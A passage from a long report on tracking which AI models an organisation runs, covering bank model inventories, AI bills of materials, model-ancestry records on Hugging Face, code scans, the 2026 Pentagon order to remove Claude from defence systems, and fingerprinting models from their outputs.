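Banks have kept inventories of models for much longer, because a faulty formula for pricing loans can lose them a lot of money. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise American banks, told them to keep a list of models in use, under development or recently retired. The list was supposed to include each model's purpose, inputs, owner, last update and latest independent check. Banks were told to apply the same process to models they bought from other companies. Such a list is much more useful in an emergency than the federal form, although the supervisors had in mind statistical models that a bank's own staff could examine.

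The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The register covers subcontractors behind important services, so it can go further down the supply chain than most AI inventories do. In a 2024 trial, supervisors ran 116 automatic checks on the registers of about a thousand volunteer firms. Only 6.5% passed them all. Half of the others failed fewer than five, so many of the mistakes were probably easy to fix. The checks tested for missing or inconsistent data and would not have detected a supplier that a firm had left out.

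A firm may know who supplies its AI without knowing much about the AI itself. In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 British financial firms. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. The regulators attributed this partial understanding largely to the use of third-party models. The firms rated themselves, but they had little reason to understate to their regulators how well they understood their AI.

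### Surveys of unsanctioned use

An institution can't list AI that its staff use without telling anyone, so most evidence about unsanctioned use comes from surveys. In 2024, Microsoft and LinkedIn published a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 78% said they brought their own AI tools.

The sample was large, but the figure is a poor estimate of unsanctioned use. An employer may allow its staff to use tools that it doesn't provide, and someone who used a private chatbot once counts the same as someone who uses one daily. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an AI assistant that employers could buy to replace these tools. Companies that sell software for detecting shadow AI have a similar interest, and if they survey their own customers, they will mostly hear from people who were already worried about it.

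Employees may also not recognise the AI they use. In a Gallup survey, one in five US employees did not know whether their organisation had brought in AI, so they would not be able to report reliably which models it was running.

Surveys that ask managers what share of their organisation's AI they can see rely on guesswork, because a manager who answers "90%" has to guess how much AI nobody has found. In 2022, for example, an IRS official who believed the agency had 10 uses of AI could honestly have told a survey that the agency's list was complete. To measure coverage, a survey would have to check inventories against a second search for AI at a random sample of firms.

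## AI bills of materials and records of model ancestry

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) has fields for the model inside a system and the model's version, which the US federal inventory form lacks. It starts with a software bill of materials (SBOM), because AI products contain ordinary software too. It then adds the models, the models they were derived from, their training data, the settings they run with and any outside services the product calls.

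### What the record looks like

Imagine that the hospital group's letter drafter came with this record:

```
Product:            Letter drafter 3.2
Model:              Model C, version 1.4
Model identifier:   pkg:huggingface/examplehealth/model-c@9f31c2
File hash:          71be04... (SHA-256)
Parent model:       Model A, version 2
Training data:      12,000 outpatient letters
Configuration:      weights compressed to 4 bits
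Outside services:   translation, from Supplier D (model unknown)
Last updated:       3 November 2026
```

When the developer of Model A announces the fault in version 2, only the parent field connects the letter drafter to that version. The IT department can then search its servers for the model file by its hash, even if someone has renamed the file. The department needs the hash of this particular file, because compressing a model's weights produces a new file with a different hash.

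The translation service uses a model on another company's computers, so the hospital can't search for that file and has to ask Supplier D. The training data won't help anyone locate Model C, but it would matter if the fault had started in a dataset, for example because someone had planted harmful examples there.

As with the dictation tool, the hospital must add which clinics use the letter drafter and whom to call there.

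### The G7 agencies' minimum elements

In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published seven clusters of "minimum elements" for what it calls an SBOM for AI.

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself: who made it, when and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The product, its components and the flow of data between them |
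| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origins, training and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, source, contents and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certificates and links to known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and reliability |

These 50 elements supplement the general ones for any SBOM, which the US and partner agencies updated in July in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises companies to extend their existing SBOM process instead of handling their AI inventory separately.

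Seven of the elements identify a model: its name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, hash, and the algorithm that computed the hash. A supplier who filled in all seven would give someone searching for the model far more identifying information than the federal inventory does.

Two other important details, the parent model and any outside services, have no element of their own. The parent model belongs under "Model description", together with the model's capabilities and known weaknesses, so one supplier might enter a precise identifier there and another a vague sentence. A supplier could also record the parent in the metadata cluster, using an element that shows when one component is "largely derived" from another. Outside services appear only as an example of what to put under "System data flow". If whoever makes the list can't access the model file, they should mark its hash as unknown,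 which will be the usual entry for a hosted model.

No element covers where a customer runs the product or who is responsible for it. The closest is "Intended application area", where a supplier might enter "healthcare".

The agencies also considered an element recording how much a system can decide on its own. They thought it could help people judge the damage from a compromised system, but left it out because countries may handle the question differently. It would have helped responders choose which affected systems to switch off first.

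The working group describes the elements as "not mandatory" but points out that some countries may require parts of the same information under other laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires technical documentation of a system's components and training data, although it doesn't ask for an AIBOM. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the list to change as AI develops.

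### Proposals for suppliers and buyers

Friedman and Leiserson think a voluntary list can't set a minimum standard. They also think some G7 elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Their starting list has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models. The parent model has its own field.

The proposal addresses suppliers and buyers at the same time. On the supply side, a government official would have 540 days to set the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials, with help from a working group drawn from industry, universities and civil society. The government would then have 180 days to change its purchasing rules so that contracts for AI systems include one. Even if everyone met these deadlines, customers would wait about two years.

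Buyers could start immediately by adding a clause to their contracts. Friedman and Leiserson's sample clause requires the contractor to keep an inventory of everything in the AI system, including models, datasets, tools and services, that is good enough for a "timely assessment" when someone discovers a new flaw. The contractor can choose the format. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep a similar inventory of their software components, and Congress requires federal contractors to certify that they don't use parts from three Chinese companies.

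The clause would cover hosted models because it includes services, but the contractor would keep the inventory. Buyers would have to trust that the inventory existed and was accurate, although a contractor who lied could face a lawsuit. Replacing "timely" with a number of hours would also help buyers.

### What publishers disclose about their models

Hugging Face runs the main public website for sharing AI models. Each model can have a model card, a page where the publisher describes the model. Some tools automatically turn these cards into AI bills of materials (AIBOMs).

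For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected data on 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran each one through a free OWASP generator that produces a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100.

The generator divides the fields into five categories with different weights, then applies a penalty:

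```
category score = (fields present / fields in category) × weight
final score    = sum of the category scores × penalty factor
```

A record loses 10% if it lacks two or three fields labeled "critical" in the tool, and 20% if it lacks four or more. It loses another 5% if it lacks five or more "important" fields. The average score was 54.31, and every record scored between 46.6 and 68.7. The last column of the table multiplies each category's average by its weight.

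| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Points before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to 57, and taking off 5% gives about 54, so most records probably lost 5% for missing important fields.

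The full marks for required fields provide very little information about the models. The four required fields are the file's format, the version of that format, a serial number and the version of the list. The generator can fill in all four without any information about the model, so every record starts with 20 points, more than a third of the average total.

A field can also be present without being useful. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. Datasets appeared in 39% of records, technical limitations in 17% and a safety assessment in 10%.

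The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every record, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had stated an intended use anywhere. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected their results.

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) report in *ES-Trace*, for example, that the same generator listed the technical paper for a version of the OLMo 2 model but marked its energy use as missing, although that technical paper says training the underlying model took 131 megawatt-hours. They also scored 26 models that can write code on how much their publishers disclose about ethical sourcing, such as consent for training data and workers' pay. The average was 1.77 out of 5 from the model cards alone and 2.82 when they also read the linked documents. Some links led to documents about a different model or version,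 so a tool that followed links automatically could fill a blank with the wrong answer.

The records did better on the basics a searcher needs, and all 97,940 had a name, a version and a package URL. But the study's results include no field for the parent model, so a record could score well without helping anyone find a model's derivatives.

The study also describes models as their publishers present them and doesn't show where anyone runs them. The "download location" in almost every record is only the web address where people can get the model. The sample covers only the most downloaded 3% of the site, and less popular models are probably documented even less well.

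### How often the parent is missing or wrong

Hugging Face has a field called base_model for a model's parent. Publishers don't have to fill it in, and nobody checks what they enter, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA*.

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 models on the site in March 2026 and found that 74.2% had no usable information about their family. The share was 54.3% among the most downloaded fifth of models and over 88% among the least downloaded. Few of these models can lack the information because they have no parent, since Lan and colleagues put the share of fine-tuned models at 99.6%.

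The text of a model card may name the parent model even when the parent field is blank. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test with 2,055 derivative models whose parents were known. A simple program that took the first model name in each card's text, without using the parent field, identified the correct parent in 54.2% of cases. A searcher should therefore read the text as well as the fields. The success rate might be lower for models whose field is blank, since a publisher who skips the field may also write less.

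Wrong entries are harder to count. Lan and colleagues report that users often copy the information from another model's page or edit it in ways that break the record of ancestry, but they don't give a figure. Other entries can't be used by a computer. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to discard parents that were generic names or folder paths on someone's own computer. Some models were also listed as their own parent, which can happen innocently when someone trains a model further and uploads the result under the same name.

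Merged models cause another problem because they have several parents. That study kept only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, which makes sense for counting families, but in an emergency the fault might be in a parent that the study left out.

Some developers also hide the parent on purpose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) say in *Ghost in the Transformer* that some claim to have trained a model from scratch when they clearly started from a public one. Bin Adil and Aamir describe how outsiders showed in June 2024 that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared model weights and argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it. When a model's parent is undeclared or disputed, investigators have to infer it from the model's weights or behaviour.

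### From dataset to model to application

The parent field connects one model to another. To find the products that use a model, someone also has to connect the model to software.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, did this for public models and code to find out whether licences survive as people reuse each other's work. They noted the training datasets declared on each model's Hugging Face page, then searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for programs that load the model. This produced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application, which involved 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

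In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Even declared restrictions rarely reached the application. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and stated a licence dropped these terms. Developers who don't pass on a legal restriction are unlikely to keep careful notes about which version of the model they used.

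The percentages are shares of chains, and popular models appear in many chains. The text-matching model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has 21 declared datasets and 1,656 applications, so it alone could produce nearly 35,000 chains, about 15% of the total. A few well-known datasets without a licence, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K, account for much of the 62.3%.

Jewitt and colleagues were studying licences, but they also produced something close to a where-used record for public code. If someone found a fault in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, they could use that record to list 1,656 projects to warn. They could also trace a fault in the dataset ImageNet-1K through 243 models to 1,709 applications.

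This record leaves out most Hugging Face models, because only 7.1% declare their training data. The researchers also limited each chain to a single model, so the record doesn't link a parent model to its derivatives. A search that started from Kimi K2.5 would therefore not have led to Cursor's Composer 2, even if Cursor's code had been public. The record also doesn't show how many places are running a GitHub application, if any, because anyone can copy the code.

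Other researchers have built similar maps. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) links 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets, and *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traces models and datasets to nearly 140,000 projects. All of these maps can miss private code inside commercial products, where an institution is most likely to need help.

### Records signed during training

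The records described so far depend on people to report accurately what they did, often after the fact. Software can instead create the record while the model is being trained.

Safronov and colleagues designed a scheme of this kind, called TAIBOM. Before training, the software computes a hash of each dataset and of the training code, and the developer digitally signs these hashes. After training, it does the same for the finished weights and their configuration, and links them to the data and code that produced them. Anyone who later receives the weights can compute the hash again and compare. If someone has swapped the model or altered a dataset, the hashes won't match. If a flaw turns up in a piece of training software, the links can be used to find every model trained with it.

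A signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether it was true when it was made. Safronov and colleagues themselves warn that "trusted" does not mean secure. Erfan and colleagues mention systems that try to address this problem, such as Laminator, which uses special hardware to certify a model's record. This would make the record much harder for a developer to falsify.

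A signed record of Composer 2's training would have shown that it began with Kimi K2.5's weights. But Cursor would have had to join the scheme and publish the result, and a company that wants to present a model as its own has little reason to do so. No one can make such a record retrospectively for the millions of models already in circulation. And if someone continues training a signed model outside the scheme, the resulting model has no record.

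### Scanning for models

An institution can also search its own systems for models, without relying on anyone's description. The best worked example is an earlier study by the Queen's University team behind the licence chains, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). The team searched GitHub for the full names of thousands of models and found matches in 721,799 Python files from 194,674 projects. Because a name can appear in a comment or a list without the program using the model, they then analysed the structure of each file and checked it against 8,968 known ways of loading a model. This confirmed model use in 167,959 projects, or about 86%.

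A company could run the same search on its private code in much less time. The search would miss programs that read the model's name from a separate settings file, and it would miss programs in other languages unless the company extended it.

Different scans find different things, and none of them replaces the declared records.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's AIBOM | Any model the supplier knows about and lists, including hosted ones | Omissions, mistakes and changes since the list's date |
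| Record signed during training | Which data and code produced the weights, and whether anyone has altered them | Where the model runs; models trained outside the scheme |
| Code scan | Instructions that load a model or contact a provider | Names kept in settings; code the searcher can't read |
| Scan of containers and disks | Model files, by hash, name or format | Hosted models; files that someone has converted or encrypted |
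| Scan of phone and desktop apps | Model files packed inside the app | Hosted models that the app contacts through its maker's servers |
| Network monitoring | Machines that contact a known AI provider | Models that run locally; usually the version of a hosted model |

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) combines a declared record with a scan. The team's software watches a program as it runs and records each model the program loads, along with the file's hash. This comes closest to recording an actual deployment, since the entry appears when the model starts running on a particular machine. The team tested the software in a simulated research environment, with a model that predicts outcomes for cancer patients. A hospital would have to install the software on every machine that might run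 a model, including any test servers it had forgotten about.

A customer can't detect a hosted model inside a supplier's product with any of its scans. Suppose the letter drafter were a website. A doctor's browser would send the notes to the supplier's server, which would pass them to the company that hosts the model and return the finished letter. The hospital would have no model file on its disks and no relevant code to read. Its network logs would show only a connection to the supplier, as they would if the supplier used no AI. A signed training record wouldn't help either, because the hospital would have no weights to compare it with.

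Only the supplier and the model's provider would know which model the supplier calls. The provider has a record of the supplier's account but has probably never heard of the hospital. In an emergency, the provider would have to warn the supplier, which would then have to warn its customers. The hospital could avoid this wait only if the supplier had already listed the service in an AIBOM and kept the entry up to date.

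### Secrecy, cost and lists that go out of date

Suppliers may object that an AIBOM would reveal trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson accept that many of the largest developers treat training data and model ancestry as confidential. They would still keep those fields and mark known unknowns as such, hoping that customers will gradually press suppliers to disclose more. Marking the gaps shows readers what is missing, but it doesn't help someone who needs to identify a model's parent immediately.

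The objection is much stronger for training data than for the name and version of a model that a product uses. A supplier can disclose the name and version without revealing how the model was built. It could also keep its full list of models private and answer yes or no when a customer asks about a particular one. Some suppliers will still resist, because their customers might pay less for a product if they knew it was mostly someone else's model.

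The second objection is the amount of work involved. Producing the file is easy, and three researchers have generated nearly 98,000 of them. Most of the work is in finding facts that nobody recorded at the time. Developers who keep automatic logs of their training runs can avoid some of it. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to turn such logs, along with code and documentation, into an AIBOM. They tested it on eight open-source projects and rated 91% of 124 fields as perfect or good. Facts copied directly from the logs were reliable, but the descriptive fields, which a language model wrote, sometimes contained invented details. The test was small, and the team itself added the logging to the projects.

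Friedman and Leiserson argue for agreeing on a short common list first, because costs would rise if every customer wanted a different one. A list for emergencies could be very short. If a supplier gave only each model's name, version, parent and host, it would leave out most of the 50 G7 elements but still answer most of a searcher's questions.

The most serious objection is that the lists go out of date within days. A hosted model can change under the same name, as DeepSeek's did, and an agent may call a model that nobody expected when the supplier wrote the list. Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AIBOM can show a system's components but can't fully capture its state at a given moment.

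The G7 elements include separate timestamps for the list, the system and each model, so a reader can at least see how old an entry is. A supplier can also produce a new list automatically with every release, but this will miss any change the model's provider makes between releases. For hosted models, the supplier needs to log which version handled each request, if the provider reports it. A hospital could then find out which letters the faulty version had written, even after the supplier had switched to another model.

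## An order to remove one model: the Pentagon and Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a deadline to find Anthropic's Claude models and remove them from its own systems and from its contractors' defence work. Few institutions have had to search for one model on such a scale.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and objected to a supplier deciding which operations its product could support. When talks failed in late February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company.

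### The search begins with a question

On 25 February, two days before the deadline it had given Anthropic, the department asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess how much they relied on Claude. A spokesperson for Boeing's defence division told Axios that it had no active contracts with Anthropic. That didn't fully answer the question, because a company can also use Claude through another supplier's product. Lockheed confirmed only that the department had been in touch. The department planned to ask all its main contractors the same thing, and a senior official had already predicted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

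President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the formal determination against the company on 3 March. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using the products on defence work.

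Only Davies could grant an exemption. She would consider one for a mission-critical activity that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. The unit requesting it had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

The deadline then moved, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found from later memos.

| Order | Issued | Deadline for removal |
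|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

The Air Force took seven weeks to pass on the second memo, in an order less than a page long. Seven weeks later, the laboratory sent a notice asking contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and report back by 1 August. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that had not were left with 23 days to search, and 98 of the 180 days had already passed. The laboratory set its removal date four weeks early to leave time for paperwork.

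### What contractors had to look for

In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), the law firm Taft advised contractors to check for Claude in the online services, programming tools and AI "copilots" they bought from others and used on government projects, as well as for their own direct connections to it. Taft also warned that they might have to disclose or undo earlier uses of Claude, for example in writing proposals or software for the department.

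Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes how, by July, agencies and even offices within one agency were sending contractors forms with different wording, scope and deadlines. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors, so a company that supplied several of them could receive several different forms in the same week. Air Force units had complained of much the same thing during the Y2K search.

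Some forms only had boxes for the contractor to tick, stating that it did or did not use Anthropic's products on a contract. Mayer Brown had seen wording so unclear that a company could arguably tick either box. The longer questionnaires were much closer to what someone tracing the models needs. They covered whether the contractor itself used Anthropic's products or models, whether anything it delivered ran on them, whether any supplier further down the chain used them, and how long removal would take.

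Some large contractors offered their subcontractors a choice of two statements. A subcontractor could certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or report that it had found some and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Neither statement fits a company that has searched properly but still can't get an answer from one of its suppliers. Such a company needs a way to report what it couldn't determine.

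Many of the questionnaires also cited the law against false statements to the government. This gave contractors a reason to search carefully, but also to promise as little as possible. Mayer Brown advised them not to certify more than they had verified, and to state which contracts and systems they had examined. Answers that state their limits are more useful than ones that are merely confident, but someone at the department has to read thousands of them and work out what they don't cover.

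### Finding Claude and replacing it

Finding Claude was probably the easier task inside the classified networks. When the order came, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on those networks, so anyone using a large language model there was almost certainly using Claude. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that Claude sat on top of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled places. Claude had also arrived through a partnership with two large companies, Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which could be expected to know what they had installed.

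Claude could be harder to find in contractors' own systems. Breaking Defense points out that software companies often subcontract to one another, so the person using an application may be unable to tell that it relies on Anthropic. The department's internal AI inventory would probably not have helped, because it covered the department's uses of AI and not the tools on a supplier's computers.

Small companies could stop using Claude quickly. Within days of the announcement, the investment firm J2 Ventures said that ten of the defence start-ups it backed had stopped using Claude for defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. A start-up can find out which tools its engineers use by asking them. But the ten were still working on replacing Claude after they had stopped using it.

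A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Most of the work was in changing the software and habits people had built around Claude. The main example is Maven, Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A prompt is a written instruction to the model, and a workflow is a series of automated tasks. A different model may respond differently to the same prompt, so someone has to retest each prompt. One of the two said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

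Programs that Claude had written kept working after the model was removed. The department could leave them in place if its main worry was that Anthropic could change or restrict the model, but not if it was that Claude wrote insecure code.

A replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon could take months. In mid-March, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

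The department later put the whole move at about seven months. If that is right, Saunders's estimate looks too long. Changing the model inside an approved system may have needed a shorter review than installing a new system, or the department may have hurried the approvals.

Some staff and contractors did not want to give Claude up. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok, from the rival company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Other staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. These sources were anonymous, and people who dislike an order may be more willing to talk to reporters, so we can't tell from the interviews how common the resistance was. One official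 said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it.

The people who delayed removing Claude did not need help finding it, because they used it every day. An inventory would have helped their superiors, who could have checked each listed use against the deadline.

Personal Claude accounts would have been much harder to check. In September, an official told DefenseScoop that they paid for Claude themselves and used it at home, where they could do as much in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. The official did not say that this was government work, but people who see such a large difference have a motive to use Claude without approval.

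### Reasons to wait

Reuters found that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay the phase-out, hoping for a settlement. Contractors were wondering whether to commit to another company's model or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

The hope of a settlement had some basis. Judge Rita Lin noted in a ruling that the department kept seeking work with Anthropic even after designating it a risk (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The administration was also divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

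The court rulings were mixed too. The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. Lin, who sits in San Francisco, suspended the first designation in an order that took effect on 2 April. Davies's second memo, dated the same day, leaves out the first memo's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply chain risk, perhaps because of that order. Lin set the first designation aside on 27 August, the day Hegseth's original six months ran out.

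The second designation stayed in force throughout and still barred contractors from using Claude on the department's work. On 25 September, four days before the final deadline, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. The ruling removed much of the reason to resist the order, but it came too late to affect most of the search.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also considered less drastic options, but accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty that would result from a granular inquiry" into how each main contractor used Claude. A complete ban saves the department from judging whether each use is acceptable, but contractors still have to find Claude before they can remove it. In effect, the order passed that work, and much of its cost, to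 them.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop that 17 former national security officials supported the request. Krumins and Ligon (2026) reported in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely. A contractor might therefore sensibly switch Claude off but keep the old prompts and settings. Its record should show whether it did this or rebuilt the system, since a system that was only switched off can return to Claude with one change of settings.

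### Ninety per cent of what?

On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters that the move was about 90% complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he was speaking about classified systems. He said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

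The BBC's sources disagreed about Maven, saying it still contained Claude in late September. In early October, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's, explains that the department missed its original target of the end of August because Claude was in several systems. The department may have had trouble finding them all, or it may have known about them and needed longer to replace Claude in each one.

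Michael and the BBC's sources could both have been right. Maven is a large platform, and Palantir holds Maven-related contracts with other national security agencies as well as the Defense Department. Palantir could have moved most users to another model while one installation, or one little-used function, still ran on Claude. "Transitioned" might also mean that a new model was available while the old one was still running. Or one of the accounts may be wrong. Michael had an interest in showing that the ban was working, and the BBC's sources are anonymous, so nobody can question them.

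His 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many systems the department had counted. Suppose it had listed 100 classified systems that used Claude and moved 90 of them. If another 30 were missing from the list, perhaps because nobody had asked the units that used them, the true share would be 90 out of 130, or about 69%.

A log from the computers that ran Claude on the classified networks would best settle the disagreement about Maven. It would normally show when each system last sent a request. If Maven's last request was in May, Michael was right. If Maven sent requests on 25 September, the BBC's sources were right. The department could release the date without revealing what anyone had asked Claude. A where-used record with an entry for each installation would also list the systems that still had permission to use Claude but had not done so recently. Someone could then withdraw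 those permissions and see whether anything stopped working.

No single log could do the same for contractors. Some used Claude through Anthropic, some through a cloud company, and some through a product whose maker had its own account. Each provider would see only part of the traffic and usually could not tell which requests were for defence work.

The department relied on contractors to report their own use of Claude through an online form and the certificates. Contracts with the relevant clauses also required them to make a "reasonable inquiry" and to report any use they found within three business days. Neither Breaking Defense nor Mayer Brown mentions inspectors visiting contractors or scanning their systems. A contractor that lied was breaking the law, but one that had missed Claude inside a supplier's product could sign a false certificate in good faith. Auditors had found large discrepancies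 in the Pentagon's Y2K records, and it would be surprising if an audit found none here.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments had already ordered the removal of another company's AI. In early 2025, Australia told its federal agencies to find and remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems and devices, and Texas and New York banned the company's app from state devices. Officials mainly worried that users' data could reach the Chinese government.

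These orders were much easier to carry out because they applied to the governments' own equipment. An IT department that manages its phones and laptops centrally can list the installed apps, delete one by name and block the company's web addresses. It can check compliance with the same tools, by looking for the app again a week later and counting attempts to reach the blocked addresses. The Pentagon could do something similar on its own networks but had no such access to its contractors' networks.

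But searching for the app does not reliably show where DeepSeek's models are running. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, and American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, offered its R1 model from their own computers within days of the first bans. An agency that used a product built on one of those copies would not have found the app or seen any traffic to DeepSeek. This hardly mattered for the purpose of the bans, because the copies did not send data to China. If researchers found a dangerous fault in the weights, however, agencies that had correctly reported removing DeepSeek might still be running the faulty model.

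### How an emergency would differ

The Pentagon had about six months to complete its search, and Claude still worked. Staff kept using it in the war with Iran while their colleagues prepared its replacement. If a fault had let outsiders take control of the model, staff might have had to switch it off the same day and work without it. The events of 2026 therefore provide almost no evidence of how quickly the department could have produced a complete list of where Claude was used in an emergency like that.

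The exemption rule would also have been a poor fit for a dangerous fault in the model. It could keep Claude running longest in the mission-critical activities that had no alternative, which makes sense when the objection is to a supplier's contract terms. If the model were dangerous, those might be the first uses that should stop.

The search was simpler than it would be in many emergencies because it covered anything from Anthropic, so searchers did not need to know the version. The questionnaires that Mayer Brown describes ask about the company's products and models in general. If the problem had been a fault in one version, the department would have had to go back to the same contractors and ask which version they used. But a narrower search could have left most uses of Claude alone, and staff who thought the ban was pointless would probably have cooperated more readily in response to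 a real danger.

Anthropic would also have behaved differently in an emergency. In 2026 it was suing the department to overturn the order, but in an emergency it would have had every reason to tell the department which versions were affected and which cloud companies offered them. Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'", so it might still have been unable to stop Claude on the military's networks. Someone at the department, or at a company running the model there, would have had to know where it was and turn it off.

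## Experiments in identifying a model from its outputs or weights

The Pentagon mostly had to rely on its contractors to say which models they used. An investigator who has no record, or who doubts a supplier's declaration, can sometimes test the model itself. Suppose Supplier D tells the hospital group that its translation service does not use Model A. The hospital group can't see the weights, but it can send text to the service and study the translations it returns.

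An institution might want to know which known model the service uses, whether that model is exactly the version the supplier claims, or whether it descends from Model A. These questions need different tests, and their answers can differ. For example, a compressed copy of version 2 of Model A is not identical to the original, but it descends from it and very probably has the same fault.

Researchers call the features that distinguish a model from others its fingerprint. *AdaptPrint* (2026) separates white-box fingerprinting, which uses the weights or other internal data, from black-box fingerprinting, which uses only questions and answers. A customer of a hosted model can only do black-box fingerprinting.

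### Which known model is behind a service

*LLMmap* (2024) set out the basic method. The investigator writes a few questions that models tend to answer differently and puts them to every model they may want to recognise. They use the labelled answers to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. They then put the same questions to the unknown service, and the classifier picks the model whose answers are most similar. LLMmap could tell 42 versions of language models apart with eight questions.

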